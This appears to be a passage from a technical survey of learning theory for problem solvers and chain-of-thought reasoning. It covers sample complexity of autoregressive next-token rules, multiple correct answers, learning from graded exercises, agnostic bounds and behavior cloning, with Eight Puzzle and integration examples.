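A learner that sees chains can fit the table easily, because each step shows one entry for it to copy. 2,517 examples still contain enough information when they show only answers, but the learner then has to search among the tables. When S can grow, these machines include all circuits of polynomial size, so if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can succeed from answers alone.

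To determine which symbol the machine is reading, the next-token rule adds up the earlier moves to get the current position on the tape, then finds the most recent step that wrote there. *Attention*, the operation that transformers use to retrieve information from earlier in a text, can do both. Threshold rules on the last d tokens can't do this for long computations, because their input doesn't include anything that happened more than d steps ago.

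#### Longer chains for simpler rules

Malach had already shown in 2023 that chains can make up for very simple rules. A single weighted sum and threshold can't compute whether two bits a and b differ. With one intermediate step, it becomes possible:

1. Write c = 1 if a + b ≥ 2, and c = 0 otherwise.
2. Write 1 if a + b − 2c ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Similarly, Malach proves that linear next-token rules trained on suitable chains can approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently. But someone has to supply the steps. Malach therefore proposes measuring *length complexity*, the number of intermediate tokens needed to learn a function, alongside the number of examples and computing time. A richer space of rules can shorten the chain, but it takes more examples or more computing time to learn. In an experiment, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention learned from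 worked chains to multiply two four-digit numbers about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

### Right answers and right chains

In the model of Joshi and colleagues, a solver errs only if its final answer is wrong. Li and the bagging paper use a stricter standard, under which a chain is wrong if any token in it is wrong. This is closer to Tadepalli and Natarajan's definition, which requires the learned solver to reproduce the teacher's whole solution. A correct chain ends in the correct answer, so every bound for chains also holds for answers.

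Answers can be easy to learn even when full chains are impossible to learn. In an example from *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, each prompt consists of k zeros followed by a 1, and each k has its own secret bit. The teacher's rule outputs the secret bit and 0 in alternation, starting with the secret bit. If the number of steps T is even, the answer is always 0, and a learner needs no examples. But no number of examples is enough to learn the chains for every distribution, because each example reveals only the secret bit for its own k. If T is odd, the answer is the secret bit, so the answers can't be learned either.

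This example requires next-token rules with infinite VC dimension. When the VC dimension is finite, the chains are always learnable, but learning them may take many more examples than learning only the answers. All the upper bounds in the table come from proofs that the learner reproduces the whole chain, so they can overstate how many examples a learner needs if only the answer matters.

### From next-token rules to language models

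A language model also applies one set of parameters at every step, which is what keeps T out of these bounds. In other ways the theory describes a much simpler situation. It assumes that a single deterministic rule in F generated all the chains. The text used to train language models comes from many people who solve problems differently, and the models usually generate tokens partly at random. The theory also assumes that the answer is a single token and that each prompt has only one right answer.

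Large vocabularies weaken the guarantee for bagging. With 50,000 tokens, the graph dimension can be up to about 73 times the Natarajan dimension, by the general inequality between them. The bagging paper reports that, for infinite token sets, no method that combines finitely many rules from F can learn every learnable space.

The theory also assumes that the learner starts with only the space F. Language models first learn from large amounts of text that doesn't solve the task at hand, and Joshi and colleagues list this kind of transfer among the questions their model doesn't yet address. It is also not known how many chains fast learning requires in general, even with unlimited answers. In the Turing machine example, a few chains that together use every entry in the table would be enough to recover the program.

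## When the teacher is inconsistent, absent or outside the hypothesis space

The bounds for learning solvers assume that one solver in the hypothesis space produced every solution in the sample. Real teachers often break this assumption by switching between equally good solutions, setting problems without solving them, or working in a way that no solver in the space can reproduce.

### Several right solutions

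A problem often has several solutions, just as there are usually many routes from home to the office. If nobody coordinates the choice among them, the solutions in a sample may be inconsistent with every solver in the hypothesis space. Tadepalli and Natarajan call this the *multiple image problem*, where a problem's "images" are its solutions.

Two Eight Puzzle positions are enough to show this. The goal is again 1 2 3 / 8 · 4 / 7 6 5.

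| Starting position | Only two-move solution |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 / 8 4 5 / 7 6 · | DR (tile 5 down, tile 4 right) |
| 1 2 3 / 8 6 4 / 7 5 · | RD (tile 5 right, tile 6 down) |

The blank starts in the bottom right corner in both problems. A macro table has one cell for this case, and the solver applies the macro in that cell regardless of where the other tiles are. To give the shortest solution to both problems, the cell would have to contain both DR and RD. Every valid order of the features begins with the blank, so no macro table can match a teacher that always gives shortest solutions.

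If a learner chooses among the solutions itself, two acceptable solutions for each of 30 problems give it about a billion combinations, and perhaps only a few of them fit a solver in the space. In the Eight Puzzle any choice will do, because a macro that works in a cell can go there without making the rest of the table wrong. A learner that stores DR still solves the second position, by a longer route. Tadepalli and Natarajan warn that other domains may lack this property, so that one unlucky early choice could rule out every solver in the space.

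Natarajan's 1989 learner avoids the conflict because its set for each operator covers every state from which that operator begins a shortest solution. A state where two operators each begin a shortest solution belongs to both sets, so a teacher who alternates between the two operators provides examples for both. But for the N × N version of the puzzle, no fast test for membership in these sets exists unless P = NP, because a solver could use such a test to find shortest solutions quickly, and finding them is NP-hard.

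Another remedy is to let the learner pose its own problems. In the Eight Puzzle, it can ask how to bring tile 1 from position 2 to its corner with the blank back in the centre, and put the answer in the matching cell. The table has 35 non-trivial cells, so 35 such questions fill it. Tadepalli and Natarajan point out that the hypothesis space then no longer has to contain a solver that matches the teacher. Even if the teacher answers every question with a shortest solution, the learned solver will still give longer solutions than the teacher on most whole problems. Tadepalli and Natarajan also mention a program by Reddy and colleagues that learns to break goals into subgoals. Its rules describe relations between objects, and finding a most specific generalization of such rules from examples alone is NP-hard. By asking questions, the program can check one condition at a time and drop the irrelevant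 ones.

### Accepting any correct answer

Under the definition of learning, a valid solution is an error if it differs from the teacher's. Dropping this rule would remove the conflict between solutions. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* also counts only one answer as right, and it names theorem proving, where many proofs are valid, as a case that needs different treatment.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, provide one. A learner sees random questions, each with one correct answer, and must give some correct answer to new questions. An unknown *reward function* determines which answers are correct. The learner knows a class R that contains this function, but it knows nothing about how the teacher chooses among correct answers. The class that must be small is therefore the class of reward functions. The class of possible teachers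 can be infinite. Up to a constant factor, it is enough to have

(log |R| + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, however many correct answers each question has.

The learner works through the questions in order:

1. It starts by giving every reward function in R a weight of 1.
2. For each question, it adds up the weights of the functions that accept each possible answer, and gives the answer with the largest total.
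3. When the teacher shows a correct answer, it discards every function that rejects this answer.
4. It doubles the weight of each remaining function that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes, even though nobody tells it whether its own answers are right. In each round, the functions that accept the teacher's answer but reject the learner's double in weight, and those that accept the learner's answer but reject the teacher's lose all their weight. The second group had at least as much weight as the first, because the learner chose the answer with the largest total weight, so the total weight never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true reward function is never discarded, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, so 2ᴹ is at most |R|.

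With 1,024 reward functions, the learner makes at most ten mistakes. A plain majority vote, without the doubling, makes at least 511 on some classes of this size. If the learner may give three answers and needs only one to be correct, a variant of the method makes at most five mistakes. To learn from random examples, Joshi and colleagues run the method once through the sample and answer each new question with the weights from a randomly chosen point in the run.

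#### Why imitation by maximum likelihood can fail

The more common approach is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the model of the teacher that gives the observed answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning trains language models on worked answers this way. The method works well when the teacher belongs to a small class of known models. But if the learner knows only that the reward function belongs to a small class, the method can fail no matter how many examples it gets.

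Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one reward function only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. If the first function is true, the teacher always answers 0. These answers fit both functions, so a model that answers 0 on the questions in the sample and 1 everywhere else has the highest possible likelihood, but it can be wrong on nearly every new question.

Restricting the models to teachers who choose evenly among all correct answers doesn't help. Suppose there is one question, and the true reward function accepts 21 answers. A false one accepts 20, only one of which is correct, and the teacher always gives that answer. The answer has probability 1/20 under the false function and 1/21 under the true one, so maximum likelihood selects the false function. The resulting model is right one time in 20, and more examples only increase the likelihood ratio in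 favor of the false function.

#### What one answer leaves out

For infinite hypothesis spaces, seeing one correct answer per question can be far less useful than seeing them all. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. In all but one member of the hypothesis space, 1 is correct for every question, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the exceptional member, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner that sees all the correct answers to one question can tell which kind of target it has, and can then always answer 2 if the target is the exceptional member and 1 otherwise. But if the teacher shows only one answer per question and never shows 1, the learner can't tell which kind it has. Answering 1 is wrong if the target is the exceptional member, and if it is not, the learner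 can only guess between 2 and 3.

If each question has at most ℓ correct answers and the number of possible answers is finite, a space is learnable from single answers exactly when the *intersections* of up to ℓ + 1 of its members are learnable from full sets. An intersection accepts only the answers that all those members accept. Any such answer is a valid demonstration for each of them, so the learner has to do well on all of them at once. In the example, an ordinary member and the exceptional one share only the 2 or the 3, and which one they share can vary freely between questions.

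Even when a hypothesis space is learnable from examples that each show one correct answer, the number of examples may have to grow as 1/ε^ℓ, where ε is the error and ℓ is the number of correct answers per question. It grows roughly as 1/ε when each example shows the full set of correct answers. With two correct answers per question, cutting the error to a tenth can take a hundred times as many single-answer examples.

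#### The goal test as a source of feedback

A problem solver is better off than a learner that sees only answers, because it can use the goal test to check its own answers. In the three-answer example, testing the answer 1 on a single question is enough to tell whether it is right.

The goal test defines which solutions are correct, so the class R has only one member and log |R| is zero. Joshi and colleagues' learner then needs no examples, but its second step amounts to searching all operator sequences for one that works. Their bound measures the information needed to recognise a correct solution. In speedup learning the difficulty is finding one quickly, so the learner still needs a small space of fast solvers.

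With such a space, a learner could get enough information to find a good solver without a teacher's solutions. It could run every solver in F on random unsolved problems and discard any solver whose output fails the goal test. The proof of the bound for consistent solvers uses only whether a candidate passes each test, so it applies unchanged if some solver in F solves every problem. For five conjunctions over 20 features, 2,258 unsolved problems are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. But the learner would have to run up to 5 × 10⁴⁷ solvers, whereas a teacher's solutions make it possible to construct a good solver without trying them all.

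### Learning from exercises

Natarajan found a way to construct a solver from unsolved problems, provided that they come in order of difficulty. To make an exercise of level l, the teacher takes a random problem, finds a shortest solution, and carries out all but the last l steps. The learner receives only the resulting state. For ∫ (sin x + x²) dx with the solution (3, 6, 5), the exercises are:

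| Level | Exercise |
|---|---|
| 1 | −cos x + ∫ x² dx |
| 2 | ∫ sin x dx + ∫ x² dx |
| 3 | ∫ (sin x + x²) dx |

The learner builds a series of solvers H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on. H₀ can only recognise states that are already solved. At level l, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It requests a batch of exercises of level l.
2. It applies every operator to each exercise and runs the previous solver, Hₗ₋₁, on the result.
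3. If Hₗ₋₁ finishes in l − 1 steps, the operator was a good first move, and the learner files the exercise under it.
4. It takes the most specific generalization of each operator's file. These sets make up the new solver Hₗ.

The level-2 exercise above is filed under both the sine rule and the power rule, since either can come first. With 39 operators, a level-10 exercise takes 39 runs of the previous solver instead of a search through all ten-step sequences. The learner has to take the levels in order, because if it went straight from level 1 to level 10, it would have no solver to run after the first move.

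Natarajan proves by induction on the level that this works under the same conditions as learning from his solved examples. The family of sets must contain the true set for each operator, and the learner must be able to generalize within that family with one-sided error.

#### How errors build up

A solver that has taken its first step on a level-l exercise depends on the sets it learned for the lower levels. Errors from those levels therefore carry over, and the new level adds its own. If each level adds a share ε, Hₗ is right on at least a fraction (1 − ε)ˡ of the exercises at level l, so its error there can be as high as about lε. Ordinary problems are spread over all levels up to the maximum solution length m, and in the worst case the errors at every level fall on problems that matter. The total error can then approach m²ε. Natarajan accordingly sets

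ε = 1/(2hm²),

where 1/h is the acceptable error of the final solver.

For a final error of 5 percent and solutions of up to ten steps, ε is 0.00025. In the example with five conjunctions, the bound for consistent solvers then gives about 473,000 exercises per level, or 4.7 million in total, compared with 2,258 solved examples. Natarajan's count is higher because he allows for exercises that are too large to be useful. These are worst-case figures, but they are polynomial in m, as the theorem requires.

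#### What the grading supplies

Even unsolved exercises can reveal most of the hidden digits. In the earlier hidden-formula example, the level-1 exercise 10•0 shows the first two of the three hidden digits, so the learner only has to try 0 and 1 for the last. With 50 variables, a level-1 exercise would show 49 of the 50 digits.

At least in Natarajan's model, the teacher still has to solve problems to set exercises. The learner benefits from that work because the exercises are graded. Each one is within one step of what the learner can already do, the learner knows how long the solution should be, and the exercises use states that lie on the way to solutions of ordinary problems.

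Without a teacher, the learner has to get its solutions from a search program. *A Theory of Unsupervised Speedup Learning* (Tadepalli, 1992) addresses this setting, as does the 1996 paper. The search has to be feasible on at least some training problems, and the multiple image problem returns because the solutions it finds need not all fit one solver. Tadepalli and Natarajan also describe a tradeoff between solution length and solver speed. If the learner accepts only the shortest solutions, the only solvers that reproduce them may be slow, but if it accepts the first solution the search finds, it may end up with a fast solver that gives long solutions. They leave the best compromise as an open problem.

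### No solver in the space matches the teacher

If every solver in F disagrees with the teacher on some problems, a large enough sample will leave no consistent solver. The learner can still choose the solver with the fewest errors on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most ε above that of the best solver in F if

m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln |F_n| + ln(2/δ)).

This many examples are enough to estimate every solver's error to within ε/2. The learner may underestimate the error of the solver it chooses by up to ε/2 and overestimate the best solver's error by up to ε/2, so the chosen solver's error may be up to ε higher than the best solver's.

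For the five conjunctions and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 90,800 examples, 40 times the bound for a teacher in the space. The main reason is that ε² has replaced ε. When some solver is perfect, one mistake is enough to reject a rival, and a solver with an error of ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples. When even the best solver makes mistakes, the learner has to compare frequencies, and the random variation in an observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√m. The following figures show the difference for two solvers whose errors are independent, at 95 percent confidence:

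| Difference in error | Perfect solver against an imperfect one | Error of 30 percent against a slightly higher one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 59 examples | about 470 |
| 1 point | 299 examples | about 11,500 |

The same two rates appear in infinite hypothesis spaces. For learners that see the full set of correct answers, Hanneke and colleagues prove upper bounds that grow, up to logarithmic factors, as 1/ε with a matching target and 1/ε² without one.

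The change from one rate to the other can be gradual. Joshi and colleagues also consider teachers who sometimes give wrong answers. If the teacher's performance is Δ below the best possible, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the teacher grows roughly as 1/ε + Δ/ε². With a teacher who is wrong on 5 percent of questions, the learner therefore needs few extra examples when ε is 0.05, but many more when ε is 0.001.

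#### Limits of choosing the best fit

The guarantee is only relative to the best solver in F. If that solver agrees with the teacher on 60 percent of problems, the learner may agree on only 55 percent. The learner may solve more than 55 percent, since some solutions that differ from the teacher's are also valid, but the bound gives no estimate of how many more.

Wrong examples also make fitting harder. The learner for control rules relies on every example being right, because it extends an operator's select-set to cover every state filed under that operator. One wrongly filed state can remove many conditions from a conjunction, and the learner never restores them. If 1 percent of examples are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one wrong example. The learner could instead look for the solver with the fewest errors on the sample, but this may be intractable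 even where finding a perfect fit is easy.

When several answers are right and the learner sees only one, it may be unable to match the best hypothesis even with unlimited examples. Hanneke and colleagues show this for a single question with three possible answers and three hypotheses, which accept {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Suppose that two particular answers are both right two thirds of the time, and the teacher shows either with equal probability. The rest of the time only the third answer is right, so the teacher shows that one. The learner then sees each answer a third of the time, whichever two answers form the pair, so it can't identify the pair from the examples. The best hypothesis has an error of 1/3. The learner's error averages 4/9 over the three possible pairs, so for at least one pair it exceeds the best hypothesis's error by at least 1/9, however large the sample.

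Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, obtain a similar result for learners that answer questions one after another. They measure *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis. After T questions, the regret can be proportional to T even for a space of three hypotheses. A goal test would also tell the learner whether its own answer was right. With that information, some learner can keep the regret for any finite space to at most about √(T log T), so the average regret per question tends to zero.

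### Imitating an expert over many steps

A mismatch with the teacher may matter more in long solutions, where one wrong step leads to states the teacher never visited. Research on *imitation learning*, in which a program copies an expert from records of the expert's actions, has long addressed this problem. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, treats every step as a separate example and predicts the expert's action from the current state.

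In the traditional analysis, the learner's loss grows with the square of the number of steps, H. Suppose each step can earn one point and the learner errs on 0.1 percent of the expert's steps. Over 50 steps, it has about a 5 percent chance of making at least one error. After an early error it may lose nearly all 50 points, so the expected loss can be as high as 2.5 points, which is 0.001 × 50².

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is often too pessimistic. They consider a learner that chooses from a finite class Π by maximum likelihood and sees n complete runs. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected reward is at most

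8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

below the expert's, where R is the largest total reward of a run. The number of steps appears only through R. If a run simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on H at all. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

The proof compares whole runs rather than single steps. For a deterministic learner, it relies on the fact that the learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The learner can therefore use the expert's runs to measure the probability of a disagreement. Khardon's argument about strategies in an uncertain world relies on the same fact about shared paths.

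It matters here that the steps share one rule and that the expert is deterministic. If each step has its own rule, ln |Π| grows in proportion to H and the quadratic dependence on H returns, just as separate next-token rules bring back the dependence on the length of the chain. If the expert chooses at random, the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action, and the loss shrinks only as 1/√n. When every step can earn a point, the number of runs needed may grow as H², even if Π contains only two policies.

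Foster and colleagues also study *online* imitation, in which the learner acts for itself and the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reaches. This can reduce the amount of data needed when each step has its own rule. When steps share rules and the expert is deterministic and in Π, no online method improves on plain cloning in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss from plain cloning did not grow with the length of the run once the rewards were put on a common scale.

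These guarantees compare the learner with an expert in Π. When the expert is outside Π, counting whole runs can give a weak result. If the best available rule disagrees with the expert on 1 percent of steps, and the disagreements are independent, about 39 percent of fifty-step runs contain at least one. Whether those runs fail depends on the domain. In the Eight Puzzle, every move can be undone, and a complete macro table solves the puzzle from any position a wrong move reaches. In a domain with dead ends, it may be impossible to recover from one wrong step. Foster and colleagues list this kind of mismatch among the practical issues that their comparison of the two methods may not capture, so consulting the expert could still be worthwhile when the expert is outside Π.
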